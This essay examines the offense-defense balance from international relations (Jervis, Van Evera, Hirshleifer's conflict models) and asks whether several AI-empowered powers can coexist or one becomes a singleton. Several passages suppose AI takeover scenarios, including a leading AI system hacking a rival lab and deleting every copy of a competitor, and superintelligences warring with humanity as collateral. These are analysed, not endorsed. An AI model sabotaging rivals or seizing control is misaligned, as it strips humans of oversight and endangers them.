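# The offense-defense balance and whether many AI-empowered powers can coexist

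## The claim and the ideas behind it

The offense-defense balance is a concept from international relations that measures how hard attack is relative to defense. For a given goal and pair of opponents, it is the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of the defense that the attack must overcome. A conflict is defense-dominant if this ratio is above one and offense-dominant if it is below one. Scholars first used the idea to explain why states sometimes feel safe beside one another and sometimes rush to war. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used it to ask whether several states, companies or AI systems with very powerful AI could coexist indefinitely, or whether one of them must win.

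A common view is that many AI-empowered powers can coexist if defense is easier than attack, but one will take over if attack is easier. The reasoning behind this view is older than AI and mostly concerns states.

### Anarchy, the balance of power and the security dilemma

Political scientists say that sovereign states live in anarchy, meaning that no authority above them makes and enforces rules. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives an example. In 1903 a British army memorandum discussed building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum favored building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that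 neither side would build, which would have left both where they were at no cost. Britain and Russia had no common government that could have held them to that outcome.

Anarchy need not end in conquest by the strongest, because weaker powers can combine. The political scientist John Herz wrote in 1942 that competition for power leads either to "the predominance of one" unit or to a system whose units balance each other and coexist (quoted in the encyclopedia article *John H. Herz*). The second outcome is a balance of power. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, illustrates it with strategy games such as *Civilization*. Against computer opponents, a player with an early lead gains land, then science, then soldiers, until victory is all but certain. Human opponents see this coming and form an alliance against the leader. Millidge thinks coalition wars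 had much the same effect in Europe in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

The offense-defense balance is how effective a given amount of force is in attack compared with defense. Despite the similar name, it is different from the balance of power, which is how much force each actor has. Two states with identical armies have an even balance of power, but both may be in great danger if whoever attacks first wins.

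Herz (1950) named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. Groups with no higher authority over them worry about attack and gather power to protect themselves. Their neighbors then feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which confirms the original worry, even if nobody wants a war. Jervis gives the example of the British navy, which had to be strong enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open but could therefore also cut off other countries' trade and isolate their colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, considered it purely offensive because a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, since the British often overlooked how exposed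 German colonies and trade already were.

The historian Herbert Butterfield developed nearly the same idea at the same time as Herz. According to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, an article on Herz's thought, Butterfield argued in 1951 that leaders could not escape this mutual suspicion, which he called "Hobbesian fear". Herz disagreed. Jervis argued that the dilemma is severe in some circumstances and mild in others. In his account, its severity depends mainly on whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and whether offense or defense has the advantage. The argument about AI relies mainly on the second of these.

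### One power or several

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called the outcome in which one side wins a "singleton", which is now the usual name. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify, as would a moral code that everyone adopts and enforces. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

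Pluralism is the opposite outcome, in which several powers coexist over the long term and none can subdue the rest. Today's nuclear-armed great powers are an example, at least so far. A singleton could also contain many independent people and groups with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, but it would not be pluralist in this sense, because they would have no means of resisting the agency at the top if it changed its mind.

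Millidge calls the two futures AI monotheism and AI polytheism. In his account, polytheism ranges from an oligopoly of a few AI systems, which game theory can describe, to an enormous population of them, for which economics and evolutionary theory are better tools. The offense-defense argument comes from the study of a few large states, so it fits the oligopoly more closely.

"AI-empowered actor" is a loose term, and it covers at least four kinds of thing:

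- states that use AI in their armed forces, intelligence services and weapons research;
- firms that develop or control the most capable systems;
- small groups that could use AI to do damage once beyond their means, for instance with a pathogen;
- autonomous AI systems that pursue goals without human direction.

A theory about states may not apply to firms, AI systems or small groups. Jervis thinks international life is less brutal than it might be partly because states are much harder to destroy than people are, and he quotes Adam Smith's remark that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation." A firm or an AI system may be easier to destroy than a state. Millidge imagines a leading AI system that breaks into a rival laboratory's computers, shuts them down and deletes every copy of the competing system. A small group poses a different problem because it might do terrible harm without being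 able to rule anybody, so the practical question is how to contain it. Millidge draws a comparison with criminals, whom a generally cooperative society can keep in check. He expects that a rogue AI system could also be kept in check, provided that offense has no great advantage and enough of the other systems are on humanity's side.

### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the claim runs as follows.

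1. Technology fixes how hard attack is relative to defense.
2. Where defense is easier, attack does not pay, and the existing powers survive.
3. Where offense is easier, powers strike first or stronger powers absorb them.
4. Advanced AI will move the balance.
5. The balance will therefore decide whether pluralism lasts.

Jervis, the main source for the link between easy defense and survival, writes that if the defense has enough of an advantage *and the states are of roughly equal size*, aggression becomes "next to impossible" and anarchy matters relatively little. A very large power might still overwhelm a small one even when the defense has the advantage. The size condition matters for AI because one actor could pull far ahead of the others.

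Jervis also writes that when states are easy to destroy, they have more reason to join a larger and more secure unit, or else to arm heavily and attack at the slightest provocation. So an advantage for offense can reduce the number of powers through voluntary merger as well as through war.

The premise about technology is stronger than any claim Jervis makes. He names commitments and strategy alongside technology, and gives geography a large part. Beliefs matter too, and technology did not determine them in 1914. European governments thought that whoever moved first would gain an insurmountable advantage, and they acted on that belief, but trenches and machine guns then gave the defense the upper hand.

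The fourth premise leaves open which way AI will move the balance. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* concludes that the balance varies from one domain to another and that the overall result remains uncertain. In the discussion below the post, Otto Barten, one of its authors, adds that people who have thought about the matter have reached no consensus, and that one should plan for both possibilities. The word "decide" in the conclusion is also justified only if the balance outweighs everything else that might keep several powers alive or bring them down, including treaties, the threat of retaliation and the size of the leader's head start.

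### Peace, survival and welfare

Peace, the survival of many powers, and the welfare of the people who live under them can each occur without the others, but discussions of this subject often treat them as a single outcome.

Whether many powers survive is a different question from whether they are at peace. A singleton might be perfectly peaceful because it would have nobody left to fight. Many powers can survive while fighting constantly, as the players in Millidge's games do once they settle into two evenly matched alliances. On the Western Front, the strength of the defense kept either side from breaking through for years, but Jervis stresses that it also produced horrendous casualties.

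Welfare is a separate question. Bostrom observes that arms races are costly even when they do not end in war, and that evolutionary pressure among competitors does not inherently tend to produce good results. In Millidge's example, some AI systems spend part of their effort on helping people, while others spend everything on growth. The helpful systems will expand more slowly and may eventually control very little, even if nobody ever attacks them. A strong defensive advantage would not obviously prevent this, because it might protect only the territory they already hold while their rivals take the rest. In a companion piece, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge admits that a world of many AIs is far less well understood than a world of one.

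It also matters whose survival is at stake. A lasting balance among a dozen AI systems would count as pluralism under the definition above, even if humans had no power.

### Why many people prefer several powers

Much of the appeal of pluralism comes from the fear that a single winner would fix one set of values for good. Bostrom sees real advantages in a singleton but also describes this danger. When one state adopts a ruinous system today, rivals may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and reformers can look to flourishing societies elsewhere as models. None of these correctives would work against a bad singleton. He adds that surveillance and other security technologies might keep a singleton stable forever, which would make its errors permanent.

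The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein argue that humanity would be safer with several AI powers than with one, in a draft that is otherwise about the timing of attack and defense. They suppose that each new superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, has a ten percent chance of being aligned with human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a ten percent chance of an aligned ruler. If many systems survive, the law of large numbers implies that about a tenth of them will probably be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity would be better off with that reliable minority of advocates. They add that humans might keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in diplomacy.

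The example is persuasive up to a point. If all the systems are equally powerful, the expected share of friendly power is one tenth in both futures. With a singleton, the actual share is all or nothing, while with a large population it is likely to be close to a tenth. Whether a tenth is enough depends on whether the other nine tenths could overrun it, which in turn depends on the offense-defense balance. The reasoning also assumes that the systems' values are roughly independent. If developers train all their systems by similar methods, nearly all of them could have the same flaw, and a thousand systems would then offer little more protection than one. Millidge argues that if no early system can take over, developers can learn from its faults and do better with the next, which partly answers this objection.

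Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves raise the serious difficulty that several superintelligences might fall into long, indecisive wars, and humanity could die as a "civilian casualty" of a conflict not directed at it. They grant that, if persistent conflict were likely enough, humanity might be safer gambling once on a single system. Their preference for several powers is tentative, and it grows stronger as the chance of such wars falls.

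### Who expects which outcome

Someone can prefer a plural world without expecting one. Ramez Naam's *Two AI Futures to Choose From* mainly argues that we should aim for a plural world, where safety comes from giving billions of people access to powerful AI, rather than one that relies on a single system built by trustworthy people. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* also invites readers to take decentralized futures seriously, but notes that most plausible scenarios in which advanced AI arrives soon lean heavily toward centralization.

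Bostrom judged in 2005 that a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually. He pointed to the historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, though he also thought cryptography might make some kinds of central control harder. Millidge leans weakly toward the opposite view. He expects close races between developers, diminishing returns as AI systems improve themselves, and coalitions against any leader. He also notes that defenses against takeover by a misaligned system would equally stop an aligned one from removing its misaligned rivals.

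In an online forum debate in 2026, one participant predicted something close to a worldwide monopoly on violence within our lifetime. He argued that the alternative was for hostile great powers to keep pointing missiles at one another and building better AI forever, without any of them gaining enough of a lead to disarm the rest. Another participant had said elsewhere that systems with many centers can be very durable, citing European states and plankton. The reply was that the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 sovereign states in 1648, and that the same territory now has about seven, most of them in the European Union and NATO. Those numbers are good evidence of consolidation, but weaker evidence that it continues until only one power is left.

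The participants also returned to Bertrand Russell's prediction, made around 1950, that the world would see a global war, a world government or a collapse of population by 2000. The participant who expected a single military power thought Russell was wrong because he didn't foresee a slowdown in military technology, which left hydrogen bombs supreme and reliable missile interceptors unbuilt. A critic gave more weight to the offense-defense balance of nuclear weapons and the treaty that limited missile defenses. Either way, several powers survived for half a century with no reliable defense against one another's missiles, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that easy offense leads to conquest.

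## What the offense-defense balance measures

Whether nuclear missiles favor offense or defense depends on what one measures. If the measure is how easily a state can destroy a city, attack has never been easier, because no defense can shield a city from these missiles. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, instead measures how hard it is to conquer a country. He writes that thermonuclear weapons gave the defense an overwhelming advantage, since a state that tries to conquer a nuclear power risks its own destruction. These judgments are compatible because they concern different goals, and the same is true of much of the disagreement about the offense-defense balance.

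### Jervis's variables and four worlds

By Jervis's definition, offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He divides this into two questions.

One question is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces that could attack. Jervis thinks the answer mainly affects arms races. Suppose each side can restore its safety by adding fifty cents for every dollar the other adds. If one side spends an extra $100 million, the other responds with $50 million, the first with $25 million, and the race ends after about $200 million in total. If each side must add $1.50 for every dollar, the responses grow to $150 million, then $225 million, and keep growing.

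The other question is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow. Jervis thinks the answer mainly affects the danger of war in a crisis. He compares the situation to that of a policeman in a dark alley who faces a suspect apparently holding a weapon, and who may shoot an innocent person because waiting could be fatal. The answers to the two questions often go together, but a country might have cheap and effective ground defenses and still keep its bombers on a few exposed runways, where a surprise attack would destroy them. Later scholars have mostly treated first-strike advantage as a separate concept and kept the term "offense-defense balance" for the question about money.

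Jervis's other main variable is whether states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. Some equipment has an obvious purpose, such as military bridging equipment, which is mostly useful to an army that wants to cross rivers inside enemy territory. Most equipment is more ambiguous, and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 tried and failed to limit "offensive" weapons. Jervis combined this variable with the offense-defense balance to describe four possible worlds.

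| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell offensive forces from defensive ones** | Doubly dangerous. A state that arms for its own safety looks like an attacker, and attacking may really be its best protection. | The security dilemma exists, but it is milder. States with roughly equal forces can all be fairly safe. |
| **States can tell them apart** | There is no security dilemma, but aggression may still pay. Peaceful states can buy defensive forces at a higher price, and an offensive buildup gives warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states can protect themselves without frightening anyone. |

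A program that finds flaws in software is equally useful for breaking into a system and for repairing it. Rivals who both build such programs are therefore in the upper row, whether offense or defense has the advantage.

### Three ways to put a number on it

Several scholars have tried to measure the balance in terms of money. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) compares the main attempts, including Lynn-Jones's own from 1995. He defined the balance as the ratio of the attacker's investment to the defender's that the attacker needs to win. If a state must spend $3 million to successfully attack a state that has spent $1 million on defense, the balance is 3:1. He wanted to isolate the effect of technology. Since new weapons spread fairly quickly among major powers, a purely technological balance would have a single value worldwide at any given time.

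Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann (1998) also use a ratio of costs, but they measure it for a particular pair of states. Besides technology, they count geography, nationalism and how easily an invader can use captured resources to pay for the conquest. They leave out each state's overall power, the behavior of allies and the skill of the armies. They also assume that both sides choose the best forces and strategies available to them.

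Van Evera prefers to measure the balance as the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer and subjugate a target with comparable resources. He also accepts a second measure, the resource advantage an aggressor needs for a given chance of conquest, which is close to the cost ratios. The larger difference is in the factors he includes: weapons, military doctrine, troop positions, geography, the popularity of governments, and diplomacy. If neutral states aid a victim, his balance shifts toward defense even if weapons stay the same.

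Richard Betts called the broad definition a "bloated concept", and other critics complain that it makes the theory circular. If the balance includes everything that makes conquest easy or hard, it is unsurprising that conquest happens when the balance favors offense. The same problem affects the claim about AI. Van Evera's definition includes a coalition against the strongest AI power in the defensive advantage, while Lynn-Jones's treats it as a separate cause of survival. The claim that the balance decides whether many powers coexist is therefore much stronger on the narrow definition, because on the broad one it means little more than that powers survive when nobody can conquer them.

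The word "offense-dominant" also varies in meaning. Van Evera thinks conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he calls a period offense-dominant when conquest is easier than usual. A conflict with a ratio of 1.5:1 might then count as offense-dominant, although it is defense-dominant if one draws the line at 1:1. The looser usage is reasonable because an attacker with twice its victim's resources can expect to win at 1.5:1 but not at 3:1. A ratio slightly above 1:1 protects a state only from rivals of about its own size, and a state with a much stronger neighbor needs a ratio higher than the neighbor's advantage in resources.

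### Contest success functions

The cost ratios treat an attack as something that either works or fails, and they assume that enough spending guarantees success. Real attacks can partly succeed, and luck plays a part. Economists who study conflict handle this with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's investment into its expected success. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, use a general version:

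E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, S is a measure of how well the attack goes, and E[S] is the expected value of S. Investments can be measured in dollars, in units of military capability such as armored divisions, or in the well-being each side gives up. S might be the area captured, its economic value, or one for victory and zero for defeat.

From this function Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two metrics. The first, ratio-for-success, fixes a level of success S* and finds the smallest attacking investment that achieves it:

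R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}

The second, success-from-a-ratio, works the other way round. It fixes a ratio R* of defensive to offensive investment and gives the success that the attacker can expect:

F(D / R*, D)

Garfinkel and Dafoe divide the defender's investment by the attacker's, so a larger R means an easier attack. Lynn-Jones, Glaser and Kaufmann use the reciprocal, so a larger number means an easier defense. In the example where the attacker spends $3 million and the defender $1 million, R is 1/3 and the offense-defense balance under the second convention is 3:1.

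A made-up function shows how the definitions fit together. Suppose that S is one for victory and zero for defeat, and that

F(A, D) = A / (A + 3D)

An attacker that wants an even chance of victory must spend three times as much as the defender, so the balance is 3:1. An attacker that spends the same as the defender wins one time in four, which is the probability that Van Evera asks for. An attacker that wants a 90 percent chance must outspend the defender by 27 to 1. So a ratio such as 3:1 means little without the chance of success that goes with it. A cautious government and a desperate one could reasonably disagree about whether they can afford to attack identical defenses. How quickly the required spending rises with the desired chance of success depends on the function's decisiveness, the exponent on A and D, which is one in this example.

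In this example the ratio is also the same at every level of spending. Lynn-Jones's definition assumes this is always true: if $3 million just overcomes $1 million, then $6 million must just overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe reject the assumption and let the balance vary with D, because a wall along a whole border is far more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it.

### Whose attack, and for what

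Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that it is sometimes better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than of "the" balance, because each balance is specific to a goal, a form of conflict and a set of actors. Most claims about how the balance has changed through history concern European states trying to take territory from one another, so we can infer little from them about a company trying to steal a rival's software or a small group trying to start an epidemic.

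The Course Correct, a blog that began a series of essays on this subject in 2026, uses three imaginary countries to show that no single number describes how safe the world is from an attacker. Countryland wants to seize half of mountainous Nationplace, and would have to spend three times as much as Nationplace spends on defense, a ratio of 3:1. If Countryland wanted all of Nationplace, the ratio might be only 1:1, because Nationplace has a small population and could not defend its whole territory. Against Stateground, which has long exposed coasts, the ratio might be 1:2. A modest improvement in Nationplace's defenses might even make things worse, if it led Countryland to attempt total conquest instead of partial conquest.

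The balance can also differ depending on which of two countries attacks. Suppose that Nationplace has built its whole army for attack and Countryland is flat and open, so that Nationplace can seize half of Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland spends on defense. The balance in that direction is 1:6. The essay multiplies the two balances to get what Glaser and Kaufmann called the compound balance:

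3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

The result is below one, and the essay concludes that both countries are drawn toward attack. This holds even though Countryland's own attack faces a ratio of 3:1 in favor of the defense, because each country can get the same effect for half the price by attacking instead of defending. For every dollar that Nationplace spends, Countryland needs $3 to attack successfully but $6 to defend. For every dollar that Countryland spends, Nationplace needs about 17 cents to attack and about 33 cents to defend.

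The two countries will always agree on whether attack or defense is cheaper. Call the balance b₁ when Countryland attacks and b₂ when Nationplace attacks. Countryland needs b₁ dollars to attack and 1/b₂ dollars to defend, so attack is cheaper for it whenever b₁ × b₂ is less than one. Nationplace needs b₂ dollars to attack and 1/b₁ dollars to defend, which gives the same condition. Either country could therefore reduce both countries' incentive to attack by improving its own defenses. If Countryland fortified its border until b₂ rose from 1:6 to 1:1, the compound balance, b₁ × b₂, would become 3:1, and defense would be cheaper for both.

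The calculation is useful, but it compares only costs, and a government may refuse a cheap war because it fears a disastrous one. It also treats attack and defense as two ways of getting the same thing. That is reasonable if Countryland can make itself safe by seizing half of Nationplace, but much less so if the other half could still strike back. According to the essay, which country attacks first depends on game theory and context. The essay also does not explain how to combine the balances of many pairs of countries, or of different kinds of weapon, into one figure for a whole system.

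### Can anyone measure it?

The political scientist Jack Levy and other critics argue that the concept fails when applied to real weapons. One of their objections, which Lynn-Jones counts among the standard ones, is that weapons are not inherently offensive or defensive. In the First World War, for example, trenches and machine guns stopped armies from advancing, but they also helped Germany keep the part of France it had already seized, because Britain and France then had to attack to retake it.

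Lynn-Jones replies that the theory doesn't depend on sorting weapons into two classes. One can ask how many resources a whole offensive would require against a whole defense, with each side free to use any weapon for any purpose. This seems right for the balance itself, but it doesn't help with Jervis's other variable, whether offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones. If states can't tell them apart, they will find it hard to reassure one another by buying only defensive weapons.

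Lynn-Jones also describes a way to measure the balance. Each year the US Army would hold an exercise at its training center in the California desert. The defending commander would receive a fixed sum to spend on any conventional weapons at current prices. The attacking commander's budget would be raised until the attackers won at a set rate, which could be 70, 90 or 100 percent but would have to stay the same every year. The attacker's final budget divided by the defender's would be that year's balance. He compares this measure to official figures for inflation or fuel economy, which are somewhat arbitrary but show trends. But nobody could repeat the exercise for past centuries. It would also hold everything except technology constant, and in real wars the other factors vary a great deal.

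Keir Lieber tested the technological version of the theory against history and concluded that it failed. Even the nuclear age, which many theorists consider the clearest case of defensive advantage, fits the theory only in part. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but they ran a vigorous arms race, which should have been pointless if defense had such an advantage. Lynn-Jones defends the theory in general but concedes that the technological balance may matter only when it is extreme. If he is right, we might be able to infer very little from a moderate shift caused by AI about how many powers will survive.

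Stephen Biddle objects that how armies use their forces explains the results of battles better than technology or numbers do. He argues that since the late nineteenth century battlefields have been so lethal that an attacker can succeed only by concentrating its forces at one point, hiding and dispersing them, suppressing the defender's fire and moving quickly through any gap. In his account, a defender loses when it places its troops in too shallow a line or keeps no mobile reserve. Some of Van Evera's history supports him. Between 1939 and 1941 Stalin moved most of the Red Army out of strong positions and into newly seized territory farther west. This made it easier for the Soviet Union to attack Germany and much easier for Germany to attack the Soviet Union, without any new invention on either side.

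Glaser and Kaufmann can answer that they exclude skill on purpose, since they assume that both sides fight as well as possible. Lynn-Jones adds that Biddle explains who wins battles, a narrower question than why states go to war, and that it may be impossible to judge an army's skill until it has fought. These replies are sound, but they limit what the balance can predict. If the balance excludes skill, then a favorable balance does not protect a defender that uses its weapons badly. This could be a serious problem with new technology, which attackers and defenders may learn to use at different speeds.

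### What leaders believed in 1914

States act on what they believe the balance to be, and they may be wrong. Before the First World War, European governments mistakenly believed that attackers had the advantage, a belief political scientists call the cult of the offensive. Jervis traces it to Bismarck's wars, which had been quick and decisive, with fairly small losses, and which observers took as a model for the future. In 1913 the French general Joseph Joffre argued for a larger standing army because "the affair will already have been settled" by the time reservists mobilized, three or four weeks into a war. But trenches and machine guns gave the defender an advantage, and railroads added to it because the defender could bring up reinforcements on its own lines while the invader could not use them.

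When the war at sea began, everyone understood that submarines, mines and coastal guns made it hopeless to attack an enemy fleet in harbor. According to Jervis, each navy therefore prepared to defend itself and did not rush to attack as the armies did. On land, governments acted on mistaken beliefs about whether offense or defense had the advantage.

Van Evera rated both the actual and the perceived offense-defense balance in Europe over eight periods and compared these ratings with the amount of war among the great powers. His ratings combine military and diplomatic conditions.

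| Period | Conditions really favored | Leaders thought they favored | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1815–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Aggressors | Aggressors | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Aggressors | High |
| 1919–45 | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
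| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

Van Evera concludes that war follows the believed balance closely and the real one only loosely. But the table's two columns differ only for 1890 to 1918, so all of its evidence that war follows belief more closely than reality comes from that period. The ratings are also Van Evera's own estimates, and many critics doubt that another scholar would arrive at the same ones. He rated beliefs for 1919–45 as roughly accurate because Germany and the other powers had made opposite mistakes, which cancelled out. Lynn-Jones objects that virtually all of those beliefs were mistaken.

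Even so, 1914 is a serious problem for the claim that easy defense keeps many powers alive. Defense really was easier, but the great powers went to war anyway. Strong defenses then helped prolong the war, and by its end the Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires were breaking up. Rival AI powers might make a similar mistake, particularly if they had never seen the new weapons used in war.

Leaders can also overrate defense. The Course Correct says that many people working on the dangers of AI and biotechnology now do so. It calls their view a "cult of the defensive", the belief that new inventions will make attack so costly that little else is needed to keep the peace. According to Van Evera, the leaders of most great powers made that mistake in the late 1930s. They still thought defense was dominant, while Germany's leaders had recognized that tanks and new tactics had made attack effective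 again.

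## Why an advantage for defense would let many powers last

Suppose two neighboring states each have forces worth $100 million and the offense-defense balance is 3:1. Either state would need $300 million in forces to conquer the other, so conquest is a bad investment unless the gains are worth more than that. One state can double its forces without putting the other in immediate danger, because $200 million is not enough. A government that overlooks the buildup, or misjudges the reason for it, has time to correct its mistake. If the balance were 1:2, an attacker would need only $50 million. Both states would already be in danger, and if either doubled its forces, the other would have reason to panic.

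Small powers benefit most from a defensive advantage. If attacking takes sufficiently more resources than defending, a small power can hold off a neighbor that has more resources. Most large states also have other rivals to guard against, which limits what they can commit to any one attack.

This argument, like most of the literature, takes the number of powers as given and considers whether they will attack one another. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), many scholars after Jervis treated the offense-defense balance as one of the main causes of war, alongside polarity (the number of great powers). They treated the number of powers as a separate cause, whereas the claim about AI is that the balance affects that number. That claim therefore needs a model in which powers can grow, shrink and disappear.

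### Hirshleifer's model

The best-known model of this kind comes from economics. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) describes anarchy as a "spontaneous order" in which participants seize and defend resources. He meant the model to apply widely, and his examples include states competing for the world's resources, gangs in Chicago during Prohibition, and male elephant seals fighting over females.

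Each side divides its resources between production and fighting. The result of the fighting follows a contest success function:

p₁ / p₂ = (F₁ / F₂)^m

F₁ and F₂ are the resources the two sides put into fighting, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of all resources they hold afterwards. The exponent m is decisiveness. If m is 0.5, a side that puts twice as much as its rival into fighting ends up with 1.41 times its rival's share. If m is 2, it ends up with four times its rival's share.

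Now suppose that both sides put the same fraction of their resources into fighting. The ratio of their fighting efforts, F₁/F₂, is then equal to the ratio of their resources, R₁/R₂, and the ratio in the next period is

(R₁ / R₂)^m

so each period raises the previous ratio to the power m. The table shows what happens to a power that begins with twice its rival's resources.

| Decisiveness | Start | After one period | After two | After three |
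|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| m = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| m = 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |

When m is below one, the leader's advantage shrinks until the two sides are nearly equal. When m is above one, the advantage grows faster and faster, and after three periods the weaker side has less than half a percent of the total.

Hirshleifer concludes that anarchy can last only if decisiveness is low enough, meaning that fighting has strongly diminishing returns, and each side's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

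These conditions are connected, because higher decisiveness also makes each side fight harder. In a simple version of the model, each unit of resources left for production yields one unit of income, and each side chooses the fraction for fighting that will give it the highest income once the shares have settled. Write f₁ and f₂ for these fractions. The shares stop changing when

R₁ / R₂ = (f₁ / f₂)^(m / (1 − m))

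and the best choice for both sides turns out to be

f = m / (2 − m)

Each side puts a third of its resources into fighting at m = 0.5, half at m = 2/3, and 82 percent at m = 0.9. If the two sides share 100 units of resources, each side's income is about 33, 25 and 9 units, respectively. If a side needs 20 units to survive, anarchy breaks down once m passes 0.75, although the ratio of resources would stay stable up to m = 1.

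The same two conditions limit how many powers can coexist. With N equal powers and 100 units in total, each has an income of 100/(2N − 1) at m = 0.5 and 100/(3N − 2) at m = 2/3. If each needs at least 5 units to survive, ten powers can coexist at m = 0.5 but only seven at m = 2/3.

When anarchy breaks down, the result may be a hierarchy, with one side on top, or what Hirshleifer calls "amorphy", in which nobody holds territory and everyone consumes resources on the move, as fish do in the open sea. His later work concentrates on hierarchy. *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) finds that sufficiently high decisiveness leads to a single hegemon.

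### How much depends on the formula

The worked ratio assumes that both sides spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, but a weaker power may well choose to spend a larger fraction. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe a related model in which each side's basic resources are secure and the two fight only over what they produce. If they are equally productive, both spend the same amount on weapons, m/(m + 1) times their average resources. For example, if m is 0.5, a rich side with 200 units and a poor side with 100 each spend 50 units, which is a quarter of the rich side's resources and half of the poor side's, and each has an even chance of winning.

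Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poor side gains more from fighting over the other's output than from adding to its own. The paradox holds only if the poor side has at least a fifth of the rich side's resources at m = 0.5, or at least a third at m = 1. Below that level, it could put everything into weapons and still fall behind. The result also depends on a simple form of production and may not hold for others. It is somewhat reassuring for a power moderately behind in AI, but offers very little reassurance to one far behind.

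Another assumption is that the loser keeps a share. Economists often treat a one-third share of the prize as equivalent to a one-third chance of winning all of it, which is correct for a single contest between risk-neutral sides. *Dynamic Winner-take-all Conflict* finds that the two are not equivalent in repeated conflict. With all-or-nothing outcomes, some combatants become extinct and others rise to dominance and fall again. Low decisiveness therefore helps many powers last only if the loser of a fight loses just some of its resources. If two powers stake everything on one contest, only one of them will be left afterwards, whatever the value of m. A war over territory usually leaves the loser with something, but an attack that erased every copy of a rival AI system would not.

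Using a ratio is itself a choice, and Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* also considers a formula in which success depends on the difference between the two forces. With m = 1, the ratio formula gives 20 drones a 67 percent chance of beating 10, but gives 1,010 drones barely more than a 50 percent chance of beating 1,000. The difference formula gives the larger force the same chance in both cases, because it has 10 more drones each time.

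The two formulas also have different implications for disarmament. Under the ratio formula, an unarmed side loses everything to even a tiny force, so Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that complete disarmament can never be stable. An unarmed side still has some chance against a small force under the difference formula.

The economist Ewerhart notes a further weakness of the ratio formula. Military experience suggests that each additional unit should be worth more than the last while a side is outnumbered, and less once it outnumbers its opponent. The ratio formula lacks this property, which is why Hirshleifer proposed the alternative. Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2006 that they knew of no empirical estimates of any such formula. Without such estimates, the value of m is unknown for tank warfare, let alone for wars between AI-run forces, so the model is better evidence about which features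 matter than about how many powers will survive.

### Decisiveness is different from an advantage for defense

Hirshleifer's formula treats both sides the same, without distinguishing attacker from defender, so his result does not prove that pluralism needs a defensive advantage. If the two sides swap forces, they also swap results, and equal forces always do equally well. A high m makes superior force more valuable in both attack and defense.

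Decisiveness and the offense-defense balance can therefore vary separately. If a fortress can withstand any army smaller than 30,000 but no larger one, defense is strong, but decisiveness is very high, because a few more attackers can change the result completely. Attack is easy but decisiveness is low on an open frontier where raiders can burn a few farms with little effort, but twice as many raiders would burn only slightly more.

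The general function that Garfinkel and Dafoe use keeps attacker and defender apart. Garfinkel and Skaperdas do the same within the ratio formula by giving the two sides different weights. If the attacker spends A and the defender spends D, one can write their version as

attacker's chance of winning / defender's chance = (1/d) × (A/D)^m

where d is the defender's odds of winning when both spend the same amount. With d = 3 and m = 1, this is the function A/(A + 3D) from the discussion of how to measure the balance. The next table keeps d at 3 and varies decisiveness. Each figure is the attacker's chance of winning.

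| Attacker's spending | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the defender's | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Twice the defender's | 32% | 40% | 57% |
| Four times | 40% | 57% | 84% |
| Ten times | 51% | 77% | 97% |

When attacker and defender have equal resources, the defender's advantage, d, gives the same protection at every level of decisiveness, m. Against a much stronger attacker, it gives good protection only if decisiveness is low. To have an even chance of winning, an attacker must outspend the defender by a factor of d^(1/m). If d is 3, that factor is 9 when m is 0.5, 3 when m is 1, and about 1.7 when m is 2. By this measure defense is dominant in all three cases, but when m is 2, a power with twice its rival's resources could attack with better than even odds.

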